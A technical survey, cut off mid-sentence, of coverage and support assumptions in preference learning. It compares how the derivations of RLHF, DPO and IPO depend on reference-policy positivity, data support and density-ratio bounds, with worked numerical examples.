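# Coverage and full-support assumptions in preference learning: theory and practice

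## Learning from comparisons between responses

Preference learning trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers apply it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and then to imitate a smaller set of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one or grade one on a fixed scale, so comparisons are convenient to collect. Two methods dominate the literature. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model, a network that scores responses, to the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the language model directly on the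 comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Theorists studying both methods ask how close the trained model comes to the best achievable one. The answer depends on coverage, which is how well the compared responses represent those a model might later produce. Many theorems assume good coverage, and some assume that every possible response has nonzero probability from the start. It is unclear whether finite datasets of long texts can meet these assumptions.

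### Responses as actions

A language model writes a response token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $y_{<j}$ the tokens before the $j$-th. Theorists mostly set the tokens aside. They treat the prompt as a context and the whole response as one action, a formulation called a contextual bandit. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, defend this as a reasonable simplification, because nothing random happens between one token and the next apart from the model's own choice: the new state is the old text with a token added. The price is a set of actions that is finite but enormous.

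A policy is a language model seen in this way, as a probability distribution over whole responses to each prompt. Its support is the set of responses to which it gives nonzero probability. The density ratio compares two policies on a single response: it is the probability of the response under the first policy divided by its probability under the second, so a ratio of 3 means that the first policy produces the response three times as often. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the responses that the first policy produces:

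$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite when $\pi$ gives any probability to a response outside the support of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Swapping the two policies changes the value, and papers name the two directions inconsistently. Song and colleagues call the one above reverse KL, while Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, call the same formula "forward".

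### From comparisons to rewards

Labelers disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, so a theory of comparisons needs a model of the noise. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the Bradley-Terry model each response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

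This formula follows from a simple model of choice, which Zeng and colleagues recount. The labeler perceives each response's reward plus an independent random error, and picks whichever response seems better. If the errors follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly those above. They depend only on the gap between the rewards. With a gap of 0, the two responses are equally likely to be chosen. The response with the higher reward is chosen 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and 88% of the time with a gap of 2. Analysts usually bound the rewards as well, so no choice is certain. If rewards lie between 0 and 4, for example, no response has more than about a 98% chance of being chosen.

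The Bradley-Terry model requires more than a consistent ranking. The reward gap equals the log-odds of the preference, and gaps add up, so if labelers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they preferred A to C only 80% of the time, their ranking would still be consistent, but they would violate the model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that a Bradley-Terry reward exists exactly when the log-odds add up this way for every triple of responses. Pooling labelers can make even the ranking inconsistent. Zeng and colleagues give the example of three people, each with a consistent ranking, whose pooled preferences form a cycle in which each response beats the next by two to one. Coverage theorems usually assume the Bradley-Terry model anyway, and its failures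 are best treated separately from failures of coverage because more varied data would not fix them.

Fitting a reward to the data is then a routine classification problem. Write $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser of each comparison in a dataset $\mathcal D$. The maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$ is the one that minimizes

$$-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal D}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

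Developers often take the supervised fine-tuned model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train the result on this loss.

Every term in the loss is a difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes none of these differences, so the loss and the predicted preferences stay the same. Comparisons therefore determine rewards at best up to a constant for each prompt, however much data there is. Getting a unique answer requires an extra constraint for each prompt, such as fixing the reward of one chosen response or making the rewards average zero. Comparisons also cannot show whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. This is harmless for training a policy, because the policy only chooses among responses to the prompt it is given.

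### From rewards to a policy

The second stage of RLHF looks for a policy with high reward that stays near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. For each prompt the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts, with a weight $\beta>0$ that sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason is already a claim about coverage.

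The best policy has a closed form. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The objective equals $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then normalized. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator of $\pi^*$ by the same factor, so the undetermined constant does not change the optimum.

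Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model because it sums over every possible response. RLHF therefore approaches the optimal policy through repeated updates. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy to increase the score minus the penalty.

DPO avoids the sum with a substitution. Taking logarithms in the closed form and solving for the reward gives

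$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is one more constant that comparisons cannot detect. Putting this expression into the loss for fitting rewards, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, cancels the term and leaves the DPO loss. It is the reward-fitting loss again, with a reward computed from the policy itself:

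$$-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal D}\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big),\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The quantity $s_\theta$ is the implicit reward, the reward function that the policy encodes through its density ratio to the reference. Training raises the winner's implicit reward relative to the loser's, more strongly when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so training can lower the probability of both responses, as Wills and colleagues note, as long as the loser's falls by a larger factor. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarization. Their proof that implicit rewards can stand in for any reward assumes that the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability.

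Suppose, for example, that a prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. This reward gap of 1 means labelers prefer A 73% of the time. Let the reference policy give A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, and set $\beta=0.5$. The closed form multiplies A's probability by $e^{2}\approx 7.39$ and leaves B's unchanged, which gives weights of 1.48 and 0.80. After rescaling, the optimal policy answers A 65% of the time and B 35%. Always answering A would earn more reward, but the penalty would outweigh the gain. That policy scores 0.195 on the objective, compared with 0.200 for the unchanged reference policy and 0.412 for the optimal policy.

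The implicit rewards of this optimal policy are about 0.59 for A and −0.41 for B. Neither matches the true reward, but they differ by exactly 1, which is the true gap. How often the optimal policy answers A depends strongly on $\beta$, falling from more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ to only 40% at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=1$ the policy therefore produces the less popular response more often, even though it encodes the reward gap perfectly. Wills and colleagues point out that, in general, DPO fits changes in probability relative to the reference policy, and a correct change does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes the more likely one.

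### Three distributions

Three distributions over responses appear in this setup, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from treating them as one. The data distribution $\mu$ produced the responses that labelers compared. The learned policy $\pi_\theta$ is the current result of training. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is where training starts, and the KL penalty measures the learned policy's distance from it. Fitting a reward model keeps its average error small over responses from $\mu$, but the learned policy's value is an average over responses from $\pi_\theta$. A reward model can therefore have a small average error under $\mu$ and still have a large one under $\pi_\theta$.

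In the textbook procedure, developers sample pairs of responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, have people label them, and use the same model as the reference. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) assume this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, as many theorists do. Practice has been looser since the original DPO experiments, in which only one of three tasks followed the textbook procedure. For that task, movie reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings from their own fine-tuned model. For summarization, they used comparisons of text from a different, though similarly trained, model. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations from a large model whose identity they did not know, and made a reference policy by fine-tuning another model on the winning responses, hoping to bring it closer to the model they lacked.

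*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset whose responses came from a pool of models that included OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4. A developer who trains a small open model on this data can read the responses but cannot look up how probable they were under the models that wrote them, and so cannot use any formula that contains those probabilities, $\mu$.

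The learned policy starts out equal to the reference policy and changes during training. Offline training uses the same fixed comparisons throughout. On-policy training, the subject of *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), draws new responses from the current model, so the data distribution changes with the learned policy.

### Responses that nobody compared

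Comparisons alone guarantee little about a response that no labeler compared with another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with unlimited data and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting the model recovers the true preference probabilities on the pairs that the data distribution compares. The theorem does not extend to other pairs. If the learner stores a separate reward for each response, the reward of an uncompared response can take any value without changing the loss. Even among compared responses, if they fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, adding a constant to every reward in one group leaves the loss unchanged, so the data cannot determine which group is better.

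A neural network assigns a reward to every response because its parameters are shared across all of them. That reward is extrapolated from the labeled responses, so it is "learned rather than observed" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). How far to trust it depends on both the network and the comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with connectivity, which is low when two reward functions in the model class can nearly agree on every compared pair but differ widely on the test responses. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of test pairs correctly. Two datasets largely about safety had much lower connectivity to the test data, and models trained on them ranked 74% and 75% correctly. The choice of comparisons clearly affected accuracy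 on the test pairs, although four datasets is a small sample and connectivity did not predict the order exactly (the model trained on the best-connected dataset reached 78%).

The closed form shows why this kind of mistake can matter more than its rarity suggests. Suppose the example above, still with $\beta=0.5$, includes a third response, C, which no labeler has seen. The reference policy gives C a probability of 1%, taken proportionally from A and B. If C's true reward is 0, the optimal policy produces it 0.4% of the time. If the reward model extrapolates wrongly and gives C a reward of 3, which no comparison in the dataset contradicts, the policy trained on that reward model produces C 64% of the time.

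Huang and colleagues describe the difficulty as counterfactual because the learner has to judge actions whose effects the data do not record. The comparisons may contain too little information, in which case no algorithm can do better without new data. Or they may contain enough for an algorithm to compete with every policy whose responses they cover well, but the standard algorithms fail to use it because they rely on the fitted reward equally, however well the data cover a response.

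## Where the derivations of RLHF, DPO and IPO assume full support

Some problems with uncompared responses would remain even with unlimited data. Even if labelers had judged so many pairs that the learner knew the exact preference probability for every pair $\mu$ can produce, the derivations of RLHF, DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO) would still rely on assumptions about support. These assumptions differ by method, and some appear only in appendices.

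### The RLHF optimum

The closed form $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ does not require full support. As long as rewards are finite, $\pi^*$ is still the unique optimum when the reference policy gives some responses zero probability. Those responses also get zero probability in $\pi^*$, even if their reward is 100, because any policy that could produce them would incur an infinite KL penalty. Full support ensures that the reference policy does not exclude any good response before training starts.

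Learning the reward is more demanding. If the reference policy can produce a response that $\mu$ cannot, the fitted reward of that response is arbitrary, and the optimal policy depends on it, as with response C in the earlier example. Recovering $\pi^*$ from comparisons therefore requires the support of $\mu$ to contain the support of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, unless the reward class is so restricted that the compared responses determine the rewards of all the others.

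### The log ratio in DPO

DPO inverts the closed form to express the reward in terms of the policy, and this derivation fails where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is zero. Rafailov et al. state the central theorem "under mild assumptions" in the main text. The appendix gives these as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)>0$ "for all pairs of prompts x and answers y" and $\beta>0$.

The DPO theorem puts two reward functions in the same class if they differ only by a constant for each prompt, and states that every class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The proof takes any reward $r$, writes down its optimal policy $\pi^*$, takes logarithms and subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$ from $r$. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=0$, then $\pi^*(y\mid x)=0$ too, and the proof has to take the logarithm of 0/0. Choosing a value for 0/0 would not recover $r(x,y)$, because $\pi^*$ does not depend on it. Raising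 $r(x,y)$ from 0 to 100, for example, leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged.

A companion proposition states that each class contains only one such reward. If the implicit rewards of two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ by an amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, then $\pi'(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response, and since both sides must sum to 1, $f(x)=0$. If the reference policy gives some responses zero probability, the equation holds only on its support, where the probabilities need not sum to 1. For example, suppose $\pi$ puts all its probability on the support, while $\pi'$ gives each supported response half as much and puts the remaining half outside. Their implicit rewards differ by $\beta\log 2$ on every supported response, so they have the same DPO loss on pairs of supported responses. But $\pi'$ cannot maximize the RLHF objective, because its KL penalty is infinite.

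Huang and colleagues exclude such policies by convention, setting the DPO objective (which they maximize) to $-\infty$ for any policy whose support is not inside that of the reference policy. They also assume "without loss of generality" that the reference policy is positive everywhere. This is reasonable in their setting because the reference policy generates the compared responses, so a response with zero reference probability never appears in the data. Deleting such a response doesn't weaken their theorem, since a comparator policy that uses it has an infinite average density ratio and their bound already gives no guarantee for that policy. If another model generated the data, the deletion could do harm by discarding responses that people had compared.

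Positivity constrains only the reference policy. It guarantees that some policy encodes the true reward, but whether minimizing the loss finds that policy depends on $\mu$. Rafailov and colleagues mention only a "suitable assumption" about the preference data. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) object in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* that the usual argument "hinges on unformalized assumptions regarding the coverage of the data". They set the substitution aside and study DPO and related methods as loss minimization. Their framework also includes methods that replace the reference policy with a constant, which removes the risk of dividing by zero but still leaves unseen responses undetermined.

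### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove an equivalence between RLHF and DPO that does not require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. For any reward $r$, the reward-fitting loss at $r$ equals the DPO loss at the policy that is optimal for $r$. If every policy is optimal for some reward, then a policy minimizes the DPO loss exactly when it is optimal for a best-fitting reward.

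This condition is also an assumption about support. The reward that makes a policy $\pi'$ optimal is $\beta\log(\pi'/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is finite only where both probabilities are positive. A finite reward can therefore make a policy optimal if and only if the policy has the same support as the reference policy.

The proposition also explicitly assumes that the reward-fitting loss has a minimizer. It has none if labelers always prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. No finite reward gap gives a preference probability of 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and DPO pushes the probability of $y_2$ toward zero at every value of $\beta$. This cannot happen with unlimited data if preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, but it can happen with small samples. If the true preference is 80%, three labels will all favor the better response 51% of the time. Azar and colleagues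 trained policies over three responses on a single comparison of each pair, with a consistent ranking. DPO pushed the probability of the top response toward 1 at every $\beta$ they tried. They argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which therefore underfits such preferences.

If $\mu$ gives zero probability to some responses, many rewards fit equally well, each with its own optimal policy. The equivalence then holds only between the sets of minimizers for RLHF and DPO, so a particular RLHF run and a particular DPO run can still end at different policies.

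### Two supports in IPO

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to avoid infinite rewards. It replaces the reward with $p^*(y\succ\mu)$, the probability that $y$ beats a random response from the data distribution, which always lies between 0 and 1. With the prompt left out of the notation, the optimum is $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p^*(y\succ\mu)/\beta}$. The method looks for it by minimizing

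$$L(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h_\pi(y,y')-\frac{p^*(y\succ\mu)-p^*(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad h_\pi(y,y')=\log\frac{\pi(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}{\pi(y')\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The loss is zero at $\pi^*$. The uniqueness theorem states that no other policy minimizes it, on the condition that

$$\mathrm{Supp}(\mu)=\mathrm{Supp}(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

with the search restricted to policies that share this support. This is not full support. Both distributions may omit a response, provided they omit the same ones.

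The two inclusions in the equality of supports are needed for different reasons. The formula for the log ratio holds for pairs in the support of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the loss averages over pairs from $\mu$, so the loss contains a log ratio with a zero probability if $\mu$ can produce a response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cannot. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can produce a response that $\mu$ cannot, the loss is well defined but its minimizer is not unique.

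The second failure is visible in the proof, which writes the policy as a softmax, $\pi(y)\propto e^{s(y)}$, with one free score $s(y)$ for each response in the shared support. The loss is then quadratic in the scores, and its curvature comes entirely from the sum

$$\sum_{y,y'}\mu(y)\,\mu(y')\,\big(s(y)-s(y')\big)^2.$$

When every response has $\mu(y)>0$, only adding the same number to all the scores leaves this sum unchanged. The softmax cancels that change, so the minimizing policy is unique. If a response has $\mu(y)=0$, however, every term containing its score vanishes, so the score can take any value without changing the sum.

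Azar and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, a uniform reference policy and data that compare only the first two. As a numerical example, suppose labelers prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ 80% of the time, and let $\beta=0.5$. The loss is zero whenever $\pi(y_1)/\pi(y_2)=e^{0.6}\approx1.82$. If $y_3$ would beat either of the others only 10% of the time, the intended optimum gives the three responses probabilities of about 53%, 29% and 18%. But a policy that answers $y_3$ 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% between $y_1$ and $y_2$ in the same ratio also has zero loss.

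The proof also assumes that the two responses are drawn independently from $\mu$, so that every pair in its support has a positive weight $\mu(y)\mu(y')$. Otherwise the data could split into unconnected groups, leaving the scores undetermined, like the rewards in RLHF. Nobody observes $p^*(y\succ\mu)$, so IPO trains on individual judgments instead. The proof that this leaves the minimizer unchanged also assumes that both responses are independent draws from the same distribution. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's answer violates this assumption, even if it has full support.

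### What a softmax guarantees

The conditions above require only positive probability. A language model used as a reference policy meets such a condition automatically, because its softmax gives every token, and therefore every sequence of tokens, a positive probability. This guarantee does not hold for text generated by a sampler that discards unlikely tokens. The softmax also does not guarantee that a finite set of comparisons has full support.

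It also does not keep density ratios at a useful size. Song and colleagues define global coverage as the requirement that

$$\max_{x,y:\,\rho(x)>0}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for all }\pi,$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. They note that $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\ge 1/C_{\text{glo}}$ for every response is enough. If "all $\pi$" really means all policies, it is also necessary, since a policy that always gives the answer $y$ has a density ratio of $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The least likely of $N$ responses has probability at most $1/N$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, that is about $10^{470}$. The bound exists, but it is useless.

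A KL penalty restricts the policies that need coverage, but their density ratios to the reference policy can still be very large. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy within KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of the reference can have a ratio as large as $e^{\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x)}$. At a divergence of 1, a response that the policy gives 5% of the time can have a ratio of about $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The RLHF optimum's ratio cannot exceed $e^{R/\beta}$ when rewards span a range $R$, but this bound is about $2\times10^{17}$ for $R=4$ and $\beta=0.1$.

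Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose constrained preference optimization (CPO), which subtracts a margin proportional to $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$ inside the DPO loss. This margin approximates one that depends on the unknown optimal policy. Their error bound for the approximation assumes that every response in the dataset has reference probability at least $p_{\min}>0$, which they call "naturally satisfied" by language models. Language models do satisfy it, but $p_{\min}$ can be too small for the bound to be useful, because the bound grows at least as fast as $1/p_{\min}^2$. The theorem also requires the margin weight $\gamma$ to be no more than $\beta p_{\min}/(2e)$. If the dataset contains a 100-token response whose tokens each have probability one half, $p_{\min}$ is at most $2^{-100}$, so $\gamma$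 must be below $10^{-30}$ for any $\beta$ up to 1. Their experiments use $\gamma=0.25$. They acknowledge that the approximation is loose when probabilities are low, and justify the method with other results.

Agarwal and colleagues make a weaker assumption. They bound the difference in $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ between two responses only for pairs that the data-generating process produces. This keeps the loss finite on the data but does not constrain the policy elsewhere. They remark that some methods add a penalty for leaving a trusted policy because the loss can degenerate when the data have limited support.

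### Accuracy on average and at every response

With unlimited data and a model class that contains the true reward, the average squared error under $\mu$ is zero. On a finite set of responses, the error is then zero at every response with $\mu(y)>0$, once an extra constraint has fixed the constant for each prompt. This is why a condition on support is enough for the theorems above.

The step fails when the average error is small but not zero. If the root-mean-square error in the reward is $\epsilon$, the error at a single response can be as large as $\epsilon/\sqrt{\mu(y)}$. A reward model with $\epsilon=0.01$ can therefore be wrong by 10 on a response that the data distribution produces once in a million draws. If that error is an overestimate, the closed form at $\beta=0.5$ multiplies the response's unnormalized weight by $e^{20}$. More data may not fix this, because if the model class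 does not contain the true reward, some error remains however many labels are collected, and that error can be concentrated on rare responses.

Some papers assume accuracy at every response without noting how strong that assumption is. Yang and colleagues, citing Hoeffding's inequality, assume that the largest error in an estimated preference probability over all pairs shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ samples. But the inequality controls the average of many labels for one pair. If labelers judge each pair once, its observed preference frequency is 0 or 1 no matter how many other pairs the dataset contains. A rate that holds for all pairs requires either repeated labels for every pair or a model that shares information between pairs, which brings its own assumptions.

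### Whether the optimum must prefer the better response

The main theorem of Yang and colleagues makes a different claim, that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective only if the RLHF optimum gives each winning response a higher probability than the losing one. Write $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ and $\Delta r^*$ for the true reward gap. The closed form gives $\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\Delta r^*/\beta$, so their condition is

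$$\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}>-\frac{\Delta r^*}{\beta}\quad\text{for every pair in the dataset.}$$

This concerns ranking and has nothing to do with support. A reference policy can be positive everywhere and fail it badly.

The identity behind DPO, $p^*(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_{\pi^*}-\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})\big)$, holds without the condition because the quantity inside $\sigma$ equals $\Delta r^*$ whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$. The paper concedes this in an appendix and argues that the condition is necessary for the two objectives to agree.

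The earlier two-response example tests that argument. Labelers prefer A 73% of the time, but at $\beta=1$ the RLHF optimum answers A only 40% of the time, which violates the condition. With $u=\beta(\delta_\pi-\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})$, the DPO loss over unlimited labels is

$$-0.73\log\sigma(u)-0.27\log\sigma(-u).$$

Its minimum is at $u=1$, the true reward gap, where the policy answers A 40% of the time. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, and both rank B first.

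The proof reaches the opposite conclusion because it omits the second term. Its argument is that increasing $\delta_\pi$ slightly lowers $-\log\sigma(u)$, so the RLHF optimum does not minimize the DPO loss. But the proof uses $y_w$ both for the response with the higher true reward and for the response that won a particular comparison. These can differ, since B wins 27% of comparisons in the example. When both outcomes are counted, moving from $u=1$ to $u=1.5$ raises the loss from 0.582 to 0.605. The same calculation would also work if the ranking condition held, so it would refute the equivalence in the cases where, according to the theorem, the equivalence holds.

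With one label per pair, the training loss contains only one of the two terms for that pair, so a sufficiently flexible policy can keep lowering the loss without ever reaching a minimum. Azar and colleagues identified this problem. It occurs whichever response the optimum ranks first.

The condition describes a property of the shared objective. If the reference policy strongly favors the worse response, a KL penalty can leave the trained policy still favoring it, as Yang and colleagues themselves say of RLHF. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) contains a similar result for IPO. If the reference policy favors the losing response by more than a factor of $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, a policy with zero loss on that comparison still favors the losing response. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 148.

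Such factors are common for whole responses. Yang and colleagues measured $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a public preference dataset and found a standard deviation of 46.7. At $\beta=0.1$, 45.5% of pairs violated their condition, though the exact figure depends on the scale of the reward model. The average correction $\Delta r^*/\beta$ was 0.20, so the average reward gap was 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model would mean that labelers were almost indifferent. But even a gap of 1 would give a correction of only 10, which is small compared with the standard deviation.

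They also deliberately worsened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, DPO won 17%, 15% and 16% of comparisons after a correction for length, while CPO won 28%, 27% and 24%. This is good evidence that a different objective can help when the reference policy is poor, but not evidence that DPO misses the RLHF optimum, because that optimum also keeps many of the reference policy's bad rankings.

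### The assumptions side by side

| Result | Assumption | What it secures | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form RLHF optimum | Finite rewards; full support is optional | A unique optimal policy | With zeros in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the optimum excludes those responses whatever their reward |
| Recovery of that optimum from comparisons | Support of $\mu$ contains support of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, unless the reward class settles unseen rewards | Rewards for everything the policy may write | Rewards of unseen responses are arbitrary |
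| Implicit rewards in DPO (Rafailov and colleagues) | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)>0$ for all prompts and responses | Exactly one implicit reward per reward class | The log ratio is undefined, and the policy cannot encode the reward |
| Equivalence of DPO and RLHF (Azar and colleagues) | The reward-fitting loss has a minimizer; policies share the support of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | The same optimal policies, even if Bradley-Terry is false | Reward gaps diverge, or DPO has minimizers that RLHF excludes |
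| Uniqueness in IPO (Azar and colleagues) | $\mathrm{Supp}(\mu)=\mathrm{Supp}(\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathrm{Supp}(\pi)$, with independent draws | A single minimizer, $\pi^*$ | An undefined loss, or infinitely many minimizers |
| Chi-squared method (Huang and colleagues) | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ positive everywhere, without loss of generality | Simpler notation | Nothing, as long as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ also generates the data |
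| Global coverage (Song and colleagues) | Density ratios at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ | A limit on how much errors grow under a new policy | Small average errors can become very large ones |
| Conditional equivalence (Yang and colleagues) | $\pi^*$ ranks the better response first in every pair | An optimum that agrees with the labelers' ranking | The optimum can rank the worse response first, but DPO and RLHF still share it |

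## How coverage enters an error bound

The harm from a reward model's errors on rare responses depends on how often the trained policy gives them. Error bounds in preference learning account for this with a short calculation called a change of measure, and most coverage coefficients come from some version of it.

### The change of measure

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Let $e(y)=\hat r(y)-r^*(y)$ be the error of the reward model, and let $\epsilon^2=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}[e(y)^2]$ be its mean squared error under the data distribution. The reward model misjudges the average reward of a policy $\pi$ by $\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)]$. If $\mu$ is positive wherever $\pi$ is, multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y)$ turns this into an average over the data distribution:

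$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)]=\sum_y\mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y)\right].$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

$$\big|\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)]\big|\le\epsilon\,\sqrt{C^\pi},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)^2\right]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right].$$

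The last equality uses one of the two ratios to turn the average over $\mu$ back into an average over $\pi$. $C^\pi$ is therefore the average density ratio over the responses the policy produces, and also over prompts when there are many.

Suppose the reference policy generated the data, so $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and another policy always gives a response that has probability 0.001 under the reference. The density ratio on that response is 1,000, so $C^\pi=1000$. If the mean squared error under the reference is 0.0001, the error under the other policy can be as large as $\sqrt{1000\times0.0001}\approx0.32$, about 32 times the root-mean-square error of 0.01 under the reference. The error reaches this limit if the reward model is wrong by 0.32 on that response and exact on all others. More generally, the two sides of the bound are equal when the error is proportional to the density ratio,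 so improving the bound requires more information about the errors.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use a related inequality with the largest density ratio:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)^2]\le C^\pi_\infty\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}[e(y)^2],\qquad C^\pi_\infty=\max_y\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

This bounds the mean squared error under the policy, which is a stronger result than an accurate estimate of the policy's average reward, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel when averaged but their squares cannot.

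### The coefficients and their order

The average ratio is never more than the largest one, which is why *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) prefers the average. The gap can be wide. If a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to one in a thousand and otherwise matches the data distribution, its largest ratio is 1,000 but its average ratio is only about 2.

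The average ratio is also a divergence in disguise. Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence with a factor of one half, which many textbooks omit:

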